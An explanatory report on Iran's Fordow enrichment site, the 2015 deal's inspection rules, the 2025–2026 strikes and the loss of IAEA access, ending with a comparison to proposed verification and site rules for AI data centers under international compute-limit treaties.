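If Iran still refused on day 25, it would be in breach and the other parties could reimpose sanctions, as the Carnegie Endowment (2015) explained. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* says the procedure lasts 15 years.

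The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five of the eight votes, so together they could overrule Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four would have needed Russia or China to vote with them.

Some critics argued that the delay could be much longer than 24 days. Fradkin and Libby's *Iran Inspections in 24 Days?* estimated three months or more, and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* put the maximum at 54 days. The 24 days begin only when the IAEA formally requests access, and the annex sets no deadline for the clarification stage before that. The IAEA could keep that stage short by requesting access as soon as Iran's explanations failed to satisfy it. But Iran would learn at the start of that stage which place the inspectors suspected, and could begin cleaning up before the 24 days started.

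American officials replied that the Additional Protocol's 24-hour notice still applied, and that the deal only limited how long a dispute over access could last. Events in 2020 showed that the protocol also covers undeclared sites, contrary to The Tower's objection. On 26 August that year, Iran agreed to let inspectors into two places where the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors soon visited one of them under the protocol and took samples, according to the International Crisis Group. But the IAEA had been asking for access since January, so it took about seven months to use a right to enter at 24 hours' notice. A 24-day limit would have been an improvement if the parties had enforced it.

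### What Iran could hide in 24 days

The delay disappointed many people because Ben Rhodes, an adviser to Obama, had promised "anytime, anywhere" access to nuclear facilities in April 2015. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, insisted that the delay would do no harm. "You can paint the floors," he said, as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Ex-IAEA Leader*, but inspectors would still find evidence of nuclear activity.

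Uranium is very hard to remove completely. Stephan Vogt, who ran the IAEA's laboratory for environmental samples, said in 2013 that cleaning and diluting the traces would not prevent his staff from detecting them, according to NTV. In March 2003, the IAEA asked to inspect Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had secretly experimented with centrifuges. Iran delayed the inspection until August. By then it had laid a new floor and made other structural changes, but the inspectors still found enriched uranium, The Tower reported.

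The renovation may still have helped Iran hide how much work it had done there, though not the work itself. The IAEA warned that the changes could affect the accuracy of its samples. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, cited Syria, which took only a month to clean up the site of a secret reactor in 2007. Inspectors found uranium particles there the following year, but NTV suggests that the inspectors may have brought in some contamination themselves.

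Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, agreed with Moniz about large plants. In Hot Air's *24-day period for nuke inspections in Iran deal is challenged* (2015), he said that Iran could not erase a sizeable facility in three weeks without leaving traces. He was more worried about smaller work, such as making uranium components for a bomb. Some weapons work uses no uranium, such as simulating nuclear explosions on computers or developing certain detonators. The annex banned Iran from doing either, but it set up no routine inspections to look for such work done in secret.

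| Hidden activity | Uranium on site | Could Iran hide it in 24 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Running an enrichment plant | Usually hundreds of kilograms or more | Very unlikely |
| Equipping an enrichment hall | None | It could remove the equipment, but not the hall |
| Making uranium parts for a bomb | Kilograms | Possibly |
| Making centrifuge parts | None | Probably |
| Testing explosives or electronics for a bomb | None | Probably |

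Moniz's argument was therefore strongest for a plant that had already begun enriching. It would not have applied to Fordow in 2009, because Iran had not yet brought any uranium there to leave traces. If Iran had spent 24 days tearing out the pipes and mounting pads, it might have passed the site off as an ordinary shelter.

Traces also show only that uranium was once in a place, not where it went. A bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium weighs about 20 kg, and Iran could have driven it away on the first day. Inspectors could then have proved that Iran had cheated, which would have been enough to bring back sanctions, but the uranium would still have been missing.

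### The enrichment plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran told the agency that it "intends to establish" the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant and that inspectors could examine its design on site. The agency replied within hours that its inspectors would come the next day, but it cancelled the visit after Israel attacked Iran on 13 June.

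Also on 13 June, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, answered that Iran had to declare any nuclear material it moved.

The agency tried again in February 2026. Iran answered that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", but did not say whether it had held any nuclear material. The agency offered to start by examining the plans at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran. Ten days later, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

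The IAEA said in a confidential report in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Reuters, which saw the report, wrote that diplomats believed the plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan that the June 2025 attacks had targeted. Grossi had said in March that much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in those tunnels. If both are right, the plant and the uranium it would need are in the same tunnel network.

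The plant is on the IAEA's list of 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran, but inspectors have not been able to verify anything about it. The modified Code 3.1 might have prevented this by requiring Iran to report the plant when it decided to build it. Inspectors would then probably have had time to visit before the war, though how much time is unclear because the public record does not show when Iran made the decision. The deal would also have banned the plant, because it allowed Iran to enrich uranium only at Natanz.

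Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that, under continuing threats, normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". Its concern is understandable, because secrecy may be the only protection for a plant that survived the bombing. But secrecy also prevents Iran from showing that the plant is empty. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. By September 2026 Iran was admitting inspectors only to the Bushehr power station, and only because Russia insisted, according to FDD (2026).

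### What satellite images can settle

Without access, the IAEA has had to rely on commercial satellite images. In early 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency could not tell what the vehicles were carrying, so it asked Iran to let inspectors check the uranium, but Iran did not agree.

Analysts have had similar trouble with Pickaxe Mountain, just south of the Natanz enrichment site. Iran announced in 2020 that it was building a factory there to assemble several thousand advanced centrifuges a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. Western intelligence agencies suspect Iran is also building a secret enrichment plant there, FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement*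 (2026) reported.

Bermudez's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), published by the think tank CSIS, examined six years of images. They showed more road traffic in 2026 than in any earlier year, stronger tunnel entrances and newly paved roads. The images could neither confirm nor refute a claim, which CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) attributes to Israeli intelligence, that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain. CSIS doubted that Iran was enriching uranium there during so much construction. This is a reasonable inference, although Iran began enriching at Fordow while it was still finishing parts of that site.

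Images do not show how deep the tunnels are either. Some analysts estimate 80 to 100 metres, based on the amount of rock Iran has removed, but a tunnel produces the same amount of rock whichever direction it runs. FDD's statement that Pickaxe is deeper than Fordow is therefore uncertain, especially since most estimates for Fordow are 80 to 90 metres.

On 17 June 2026 Iran promised the United States that it would maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme. Images showed that work at Pickaxe continued, which FDD called a violation. Iran could hardly argue that the work was unrelated to its nuclear programme, because it had described the site as a centrifuge factory. But it could argue that construction already under way was part of the status quo, and images cannot settle that question.

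The Additional Protocol would have helped at Pickaxe even if the site was a centrifuge assembly factory, as Iran said. Iran would have had to declare the factory, and inspectors could have asked to visit without accusing Iran of hiding an enrichment plant. As it is, Iran has reportedly never answered the IAEA's requests for information and access.

### The excavation north of Isfahan

In November 2026 analysts reported another large excavation in central Iran. *A New UGF Near Isfahan* (Lair, 2026) described tunnels in a mountain north of Isfahan (UGF stands for underground facility). A week later the Institute for Science and International Security described an underground site near Behjatabad, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility*. Both reports describe the same site. The institute puts Behjatabad 62 km from both the Isfahan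 nuclear site and Pickaxe, which fits Lair's coordinates. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) also quotes Lair and the institute on it as a single site.

The two accounts agree on most of what the images show. Iran began clearing land in December 2025 or January 2026 and kept building through the war. Lair expects five tunnel entrances, and the institute counted at least four in use on 24 November. Both saw an area that was probably for storing explosives. The institute also saw checkpoints and the start of a fence that may eventually enclose about 49 square kilometres.

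Lair thinks the site will be a missile base for the Revolutionary Guards, because its location and entrances resemble those of other Iranian bases. The institute also considers a missile base or another military use possible, but says it cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. That is compatible with Lair's view, which is about the most likely use. A missile base does seem more likely, since Iran has built many of them and very few enrichment plants.

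Lair also says he will reconsider if Iran finishes the site without the above-ground buildings that missile bases usually have, such as garages and halls for checking missiles. Later images could make his explanation much more or less likely, but they would not show what was inside the tunnels. Western governments could be confident about Fordow only once they knew about the centrifuge equipment.

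Under the deal, the IAEA could have asked Iran to explain the excavation and then requested access. The Bipartisan Policy Center complained that the procedure put the burden of proof on the agency and discouraged "long shots". On the public evidence, Behjatabad would have been a long shot. If Lair is right that the site is a missile base, Iran would have had ordinary military secrets to protect there, and the IAEA would have used up political support to inspect it. Waiting for clearer images would have been easier, but if the site was nuclear, Iran could have used the time to finish it.

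## Did bombing achieve what conversion had not?

Bombing stopped enrichment at Fordow and probably wrecked the plant, whereas conversion had left it able to restart within days. The bombing also ended inspections there. Since June 2025, nobody outside Iran has been able to check what survives inside the mountain, or where all of the country's 60% enriched uranium is.

### The attack of 22 June 2025

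Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, but it had no weapon that could reach Fordow's centrifuges. The United States joined for one night. Starting at about 2:10 a.m. Iranian time on 22 June, B-2 bombers dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs, and cruise missiles struck Isfahan, all in less than half an hour. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that two of the bombs hit Natanz, which leaves 12 for Fordow. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that the United States had never used the GBU-57 in an attack before.

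Most published estimates of the halls' depth exceed the roughly 60 metres that a GBU-57 can penetrate. The planners therefore aimed at two existing ventilation shafts that ran down through the rock. Iran had tried to cover the shafts with concrete a few days before the strike. General Dan Caine told reporters on 26 June that the planners had assigned six bombs to each shaft: one to break the concrete cap, four to fall down the shaft and explode inside, and one in reserve.

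Satellite images show bomb holes at both shafts, but they cannot show the halls. Decker Eveleth, a satellite imagery specialist, told reporters the centrifuge hall was "too deeply buried for us to evaluate", according to ThePrint. David Albright thought the plant was "probably toast".

Albright's guess is reasonable, but it is still a guess. Centrifuge rotors spin so fast that a strong shock can destroy them, and explosions do more damage inside a closed tunnel than in the open. The IAEA reported in September 2025 that Fordow "is expected to have suffered very significant damage". At Natanz, by contrast, the agency had "indications of direct impacts" on the underground halls.

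### Competing assessments

| Date | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Donald Trump | The main enrichment sites were "completely and totally obliterated" |
| June 2025 | General Caine | All three sites suffered severe damage; intelligence agencies would judge the details |
| June 2025 | Leaked report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | A delay of months; some centrifuges intact and Fordow's lower levels still operational |
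| June 2025 | Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | A delay of "many years" |
| June 2025 | Iran | At first "quite superficial" damage, later "significant and serious" |
| July 2025 | Pentagon | A delay of about two years |
| September 2025 | IAEA | "Very significant damage" expected at Fordow |
| January 2026 | Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister | "You destroyed the facilities, the machines" |
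| May 2026 | US intelligence, according to Reuters | Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb |

Some of these statements are about damage to buildings and others are about how long the attack delayed a bomb, so they conflict less than they seem to. By June 2025 Iran had enough 60% enriched uranium for several bombs if it were enriched further, and a small hidden plant could have done this for the first bomb within weeks. The attack could therefore have destroyed Fordow completely and still delayed a bomb by only months.

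*US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports American estimates that fit this explanation. Before the attack, US agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to enrich the uranium and build a weapon. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, so the attack had added roughly six months.

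The assessments conflict over whether centrifuges at Fordow survived. The leaked report suggested that some had, but CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* points out that the report was a low-confidence assessment, expected to be revised as more information came in. Araghchi's admission, quoted in CBS News' *Satellite images show Iranian sites before and after airstrikes* (2026), carries more weight because Iran had first played down the damage. He added that "the technology cannot be bombed".

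Analysts also disagreed about how quickly Iran could recover. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* contrasts the Israeli estimate, which the head of the CIA reportedly shared, with that of the American specialists James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis. Acton and Lewis thought Iran could build a weapon within a year if it restarted surviving centrifuges, made new ones, opened an undeclared plant and used the uranium it already had. CSIS thought this would need a lot to go right but could not be ruled out. Israel knows Iran's programme unusually well, though its government had an interest in presenting the war as a success.

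### Fordow since the attack

In July 2025 Iran built roads to the impact points and covered the craters with soil, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Iran Update*. A crane stood briefly near one of the shafts. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks Iran was assessing the damage. By November the machinery had gone, the holes were full of earth and the site was almost dormant. The tunnel entrances were also buried, and the institute thought that probably nobody had entered through them. To use the plant again, Iran would have to repair or replace the ventilation system as well as the centrifuges.

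There is no public evidence that the United States or Israel hit Fordow again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. FDD (2026) reported in early March that the IAEA had confirmed new strikes on Natanz and Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security found little new damage at the enrichment plants, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Most of the nuclear targets the Institute identified were places where it believed Iran had worked on the weapon itself.

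The institute thought these strikes had significantly lengthened the time Iran would need to make a weapon. US agencies had not changed their estimate by early May. Reuters' sources explained that American forces had concentrated on conventional military targets, and some analysts said few of the remaining nuclear targets could be destroyed easily and safely. The killing of Iranian scientists makes any estimate less certain. Albright told Reuters that know-how can certainly be destroyed, even though knowledge can't be bombed.

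Iran has since made Fordow harder to reach by road. Between 10 and 18 May 2026 it placed earth banks, rocks and other objects along the roads to the tunnels, according to Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026). The obstacles don't block the roads, but they would slow vehicles by forcing them to make a series of sharp turns. They were still there on 21 June, and the tunnel entrances were still covered with earth.

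One likely purpose of the obstacles is to delay a ground raid. Reuters had reported on 4 May that US officials were considering raids to seize the uranium thought to be at Isfahan. The obstacles could mean Iran has something valuable inside Fordow, but Iran might take the same precaution at an empty site.

### Inspectors shut out

The IAEA stopped field inspections because of the Israeli attacks, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency on 2 July 2025. Reuters reported that Iran later allowed some inspections at undamaged sites but, by mid-November 2026, had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

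Grossi seemed to expect a breakthrough in June 2026, when he said inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief* (2026). Those inspections did not take place, and in October he asked the UN Security Council for immediate access, saying Iran was legally obliged to grant it, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In the three months before the IAEA board met in November, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to a visit.

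Iran's reluctance is easy to understand, because inspection had not protected Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, which were all declared sites under IAEA safeguards. Grossi told the Security Council two days before the American attack that "armed attacks on nuclear facilities should never take place". An inspector's report on which machines survived could also help an enemy choose its next targets. But the four governments also had a strong argument, because the missing information includes the location of enough uranium for about ten bombs.

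The IAEA believes about half of Iran's roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% was in the tunnels at Isfahan, but it cannot confirm this. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the IAEA still thought in November 2025 that the enriched uranium had not left the three bombed sites. Iran claimed to have moved nuclear material out of Fordow before the attack, but any that stayed behind may be under the rubble.

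Satellites would probably detect any attempt to reopen the known tunnels, because Iran could hardly do so without disturbing the earth that blocks the entrances. In that limited sense the earth works like an inspector's seal, except that nobody recorded what was behind it.

### Bombing and conversion compared

| Measure | Conversion, 2016–2019 | Bombing, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at Fordow | 1,044 in working order, none enriching uranium | About 2,700 before the attack; probably few or none usable |
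| Machines removed from Fordow | 1,666 in monitored storage at Natanz | Location unverified since 2021 |
| Uranium at Fordow | None beyond recorded traces | Unknown |
| Iran's enriched uranium | Capped at 300 kg of low-enriched UF6, and verified | About 440 kg at 60%, plus less enriched material, none of it verified |
| Inspectors' access to Fordow | Daily if they asked | None |
| How long the effect lasted | Three years and ten months | Over 17 months so far |
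| Time needed to restart | Four days | Unknown, but probably many months |
| What Iran did next | Complied until a year after the US withdrawal, then broke the limits in steps | Kept inspectors out and built at other underground sites |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to either method. Iran had agreed to conversion as part of a deal that included nationwide caps and sanctions relief. The bombing came after that deal had collapsed, when Iran had far more enriched uranium and much better centrifuges. The attack also didn't cause every gap in the IAEA's knowledge, since the agency had lost track of centrifuge production in 2021.

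People who favour the use of force can argue that nothing else removed the plant. Iran had refused to close Fordow since 2012, and the 2015 deal left a third of its centrifuges in place. At the production rate of early 2025, and with a steady supply of 20% enriched uranium, Fordow would have made more than 500 kg of 60% enriched uranium by December 2026, more than doubling Iran's stock. After the attack, the Institute for Science and International Security saw no sign that Iran could enrich uranium in any significant amount.

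The damage may also last. To rebuild, Iran would have to import equipment despite UN sanctions, which have been back in force since 2025. It might also hesitate to rebuild a site that the United States has shown it can hit.

The opposing view is that bombing destroyed the inspectors' knowledge that any future limit depends on. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) says that the June 2025 strikes set the programme back and halted enrichment to near weapon grade, but that key materials and technologies survived and the programme "cannot be bombed away". The 2015 deal could set precise limits because inspectors knew how many centrifuges and how much uranium Iran had. A new agreement would have to start from Iran's account of what survived, and inspectors would have no continuous record to check it against.

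Bombing did more than conversion to stop Fordow from working. But conversion took the uranium out of Fordow, while the deal's caps kept Iran's stock small and weakly enriched. By June 2025, the plant had already produced its most dangerous material, uranium that was nearly weapon grade. The attack hit the machines, but the uranium probably survived.

Estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb also favour the deal. US officials said that under the 2015 limits Iran would need a year just to produce the uranium for one bomb. After the bombing, US agencies thought it could produce the uranium and build the weapon in nine months to a year. The deal also had inspectors who could report a breach, whereas the later estimate relies on intelligence agencies noticing any move towards a bomb.

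The advantage of bombing is less secure because Iran has continued to build underground, including at Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz. Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026) reports that the site is believed to be able to withstand powerful bunker-busting bombs. If Iran moves enrichment to a place like that, the United States might have to develop another weapon, as it did for Fordow.

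The strike on Fordow caused no known casualties. The wider war of 2026 killed thousands of people, according to the Arms Control Association, without fundamentally changing the state of the nuclear programme.

### Proposals for underground plants

In May 2025, before the bombing, the Trump administration offered Iran a deal that, like the 2015 one, would have stopped enrichment at Fordow without destroying the site. American negotiators later demanded that Iran dismantle it.

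In 2015, dismantling Fordow would have meant unbolting centrifuges and pipes while inspectors counted them. After the bombing, workers would first have to dig out the entrances and make the tunnels safe, which are also the first steps in repairing the site. Leaving Fordow buried would be cheaper and quicker, but then nobody could count the machines or look for uranium. A compromise might be to let inspectors in once and then seal the tunnels permanently.

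The memorandum that the United States and Iran agreed in June 2026 avoided this choice by naming no nuclear site at all. US officials read its 14 points to reporters on 17 June, and Iran had not released the text, according to CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026). Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) is a transcript of what the officials read out. The nuclear terms were short:

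- Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons.
- The two sides would agree on what to do with the enriched uranium, at a minimum diluting it on site under IAEA supervision.
- They would discuss enrichment as part of a final deal, due within 60 days unless both agreed to extend the talks.
- Until then, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region.

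At Fordow, the promise to keep things as they were presumably meant leaving the tunnels buried. It was hard to verify at any other site. The 2015 deal had required a baseline at Fordow, but the IAEA had no comparable baseline for any bombed site, and the memorandum did not require Iran to provide one before the talks.

Dilution would have made the uranium much less dangerous without getting rid of it. Mixing 440 kg of 60% uranium with natural uranium to reach 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 deal, would have produced about 8,800 kg. That is more than 40 times the amount of uranium the deal let Iran keep, and it would still have contained enough uranium-235 for about a dozen bombs. But Iran would have needed about 930 separative work units (SWU) to turn it back into one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium, roughly ten times as much work as from 60%. The bombing would have helped the negotiators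 here, because Iran, with few working centrifuges, could not have done that work quickly. But inspectors would first have had to return to find the uranium and supervise the mixing.

The memorandum soon collapsed. Araghchi said fighting resumed 15 days after the June agreement, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). He asked what the point of a new agreement would be if the other side violated it two months later. The United States had already left the 2015 deal, and the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026 both came while it was negotiating with Iran.

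By November the United States wanted nuclear concessions at the start of any deal, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). Iran had insisted for months that sanctions relief and the release of its frozen money come first. Mediators from Qatar and Pakistan reportedly proposed a 3.67% limit on enrichment, the same as in the 2015 deal. Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) relayed the report on 10 November and said a preliminary agreement might be close.

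Eleven days later the talks had stalled. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment. Such a ban would cover Fordow without a separate rule for the site, but it would restrict Iran more than the 2015 deal did. Araghchi said Iran would discuss its 60% uranium but would not send it abroad, and the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council took the same position in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. That position still allows the uranium to be diluted inside Iran, which both sides had accepted as the minimum in June.

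On 7 December 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). He also said Iran could rebuild the damaged nuclear installations with its own expertise.

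## What would site-specific rules for AI data centers look like?

Site-specific rules for AI data centers would probably combine a list of permitted sites with limits on what each one may do. The main proposals for international limits on AI sort data centers by size, and none singles out one site the way the 2015 deal singled out Fordow. The most detailed proposal would allow large groups of AI chips only at declared and monitored sites, but it would not prohibit building a declared site inside a mountain, where Fordow is.

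### Why limit computing power?

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Running the finished model, for example to answer questions, is called inference. Both use the same specialised chips, but training the most advanced models takes thousands of them working together for weeks or months.

Some researchers want governments to stop such training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Experts disagree widely about that risk. Scher and colleagues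 accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

Proposed rules limit the computation used in training as a substitute for limiting what models can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it and computation is easier to measure. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires international approval for those above 10^22. It also restricts research, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year.

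The draft measures groups of chips against the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. In training, one H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP a second, so the time that *n* of them need to reach the ban is

time in seconds = 10^24 / (*n* × 10^15)

For 10,000 H100s this comes to about 28 hours.

A cap on the number of chips a country may own would slow its AI training, much as the cap on centrifuges slowed enrichment in Iran, but it would not affect where the chips are. A country allowed a million H100s could put a tenth of them in a bunker, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. Other governments might not know about the bunker, might be unable to destroy it, or might know about it but have no inspectors inside. Fordow has presented all three problems at one time or another.

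A protected data center is not necessarily a sign of cheating. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) reports that drone strikes on several Amazon data centers led the industry to discuss putting data centers underground, despite the expense. Iran also defended Fordow as a shelter from attack.

### What the proposals say about sites

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The country would have to register the location, type and number of the chips and how they are connected, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that only this one would gather chips into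 monitored facilities.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) focuses on checking compliance. Inspectors would have to account for everything that known data centers do and confirm that there are no hidden ones. The plan has six layers of checks, so that if one fails, the others still work. One layer uses functions built into the chips, two use external devices, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

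In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), Aguirre proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA. Chips would report directly to the agency how much computation they had done.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue instead that countries can deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival projects, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, bombs. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also want data centers built in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

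| Proposal | Registration | Location | Inspection | Sabotage or force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Every group of chips above 16 H100s | Declared sites that inspectors can reach, for example within 12 hours of an international airport | Continuous at declared sites; within 24 hours at suspected ones | Allowed as a last resort |
| Baker and colleagues | Register of chip locations | No restriction | On-site inspectors, cameras and visits to suspected sites | Not part of the plan |
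| Aguirre | Chip locations and computation totals | No restriction | Automatic reports from chips | Off switches built into chips |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Greater openness about data centers | Away from cities | Largely espionage | Main means of enforcement |

The MIRI draft would work best against a hidden site in a small country. Inspecting a suspected site would require the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the 2015 deal, by contrast, the Western members of the Joint Commission could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. The draft includes intelligence gathering and asylum for whistleblowers to help compensate. If these measures produced strong evidence and the inspection was still blocked, the remaining options would be sanctions, sabotage or force.

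Declared sites could also be hard to verify. The draft allows fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks at data centers that matter for national security. The 2015 deal did the opposite at Fordow, giving inspectors daily access to Iran's most protected plant. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argued that physical access can often make up for verification technology that does not exist yet. A military bunker with few inspectors would need that technology most. As a fallback, the draft requires chips to be switched off if the treaty's technical body cannot verify their use, but the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions.

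The draft also bans "deliberate concealment measures" that interfere with satellites and other remote monitoring. This rule would prohibit a secret tunnel but not a declared bunker. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in known places partly because other countries could then disable them more easily, and a bunker would defeat that purpose.

### Should countries agree not to protect their data centers?

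Hardened sites are a bigger problem for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, because their whole approach depends on sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a determined military could put its data centers underground, where bombs and cyberattacks would not easily reach them. Concealed sites would also make it harder to tell when a rival was getting close. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that threats of sabotage keep the situation stable only while countries can see and disrupt one another's projects.

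AI Frontiers adds that counting chips and data centers may reveal little about AI progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than competing American models. A government that misjudges a rival's progress may act too late or attack a harmless data center.

A reader defending the sabotage approach replied to Wildeford and Delaney that countries could agree to concentrate their computing and not harden it against attack. This proposal is closer to the reasoning behind the Fordow rule than anything in the MIRI draft. It has a precedent in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, and later to one, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. But both countries had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. A country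 with exposed data centers and no such deterrent would be taking a greater risk. Iran also had no such deterrent, and it refused to give up its underground site at Fordow.

### Fordow's terms and possible counterparts

Scher and colleagues cite the 2015 deal as a precedent for sanctions and the American attack on Fordow as a precedent for military action, but they do not use either as a model for site-specific rules. For registration and inspection, they draw on IAEA safeguards and on treaties covering missiles and chemical weapons. None of the four proposals makes the comparisons in the table below, but several of the data center rules come from the MIRI draft.

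| Rule in the 2015 deal | Possible rule for a protected data center | Origin of the data center rule |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment only at Natanz | Large groups of AI chips only at listed sites | MIRI draft |
| No enrichment at Fordow | No training at this site | Adapted from the draft, which limits training everywhere |
| No uranium at Fordow | No fast connections between groups of chips | Adapted from the draft's optional limits on bandwidth |
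| 348 centrifuges for stable isotopes | Some chips kept for running approved models | Adapted from the draft, which allows inference at any monitored site |
| 696 centrifuges left idle | Other chips switched off and checked continuously | MIRI draft, for chips whose use inspectors cannot verify |
| Only IR-1 centrifuges | Only older or deliberately slowed chips | Adapted from the draft's optional limits on speed |
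| Surplus equipment in monitored storage at Natanz | Network equipment in monitored storage at another site | Not in any of the four proposals |
| Daily access if inspectors ask | Continuous on-site checks | MIRI draft |

The uranium ban is the hardest rule to copy, because a data center that is allowed to run models already has the chips and electricity needed to train them. The closest equivalent to uranium that a rule could withhold is a fast network between the chips.

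### Where the comparison is weak

Iran needed four days to restart enrichment at Fordow, even though its equipment was ready. A data center with a suitable network could switch from running AI models to training one by loading different software, perhaps within hours.

Engineers can slow the change by altering the network. With 2025 methods, training required much faster connections between chips than inference did. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a design for 8,192 chips that uses 292 network switches, each cabled to many others. Removing the switches would be like removing the pipes between Fordow's cascades, and inspectors could see anyone putting the switches back.

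Computing leaves behind nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors look for in an enrichment plant. A chip looks the same whether it has trained a new model or run an old one. Training produces a computer file. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Inspectors would have to monitor the computing as it happened or keep records they could trust. If the monitoring stopped for a week, inspectors who visited later could not tell what the chips had done in that time. The 24-day procedure in the 2015 deal would be far too slow to prove that a data center had trained a model.

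A visit could still expose an undeclared data center. Under the MIRI draft, having the chips there would be a violation, just as having centrifuge equipment at an unlisted site was under the 2015 deal. The host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, while officials from other countries could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Removing 10,000 H100s in that time would mean taking out about 1,250 eight-chip servers, although one person could remove a trained model on a memory stick or over a network cable.

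A rule for one bunker would achieve little if its owner could train the same model across ten ordinary buildings. Dividing enrichment between plants means moving uranium between them, but data centers can exchange their results by cable. AI Frontiers predicts that the development of superintelligence will be widely decentralised, and Koopmanschap and Barten list training over slower connections among the trends that will make limits harder to enforce.

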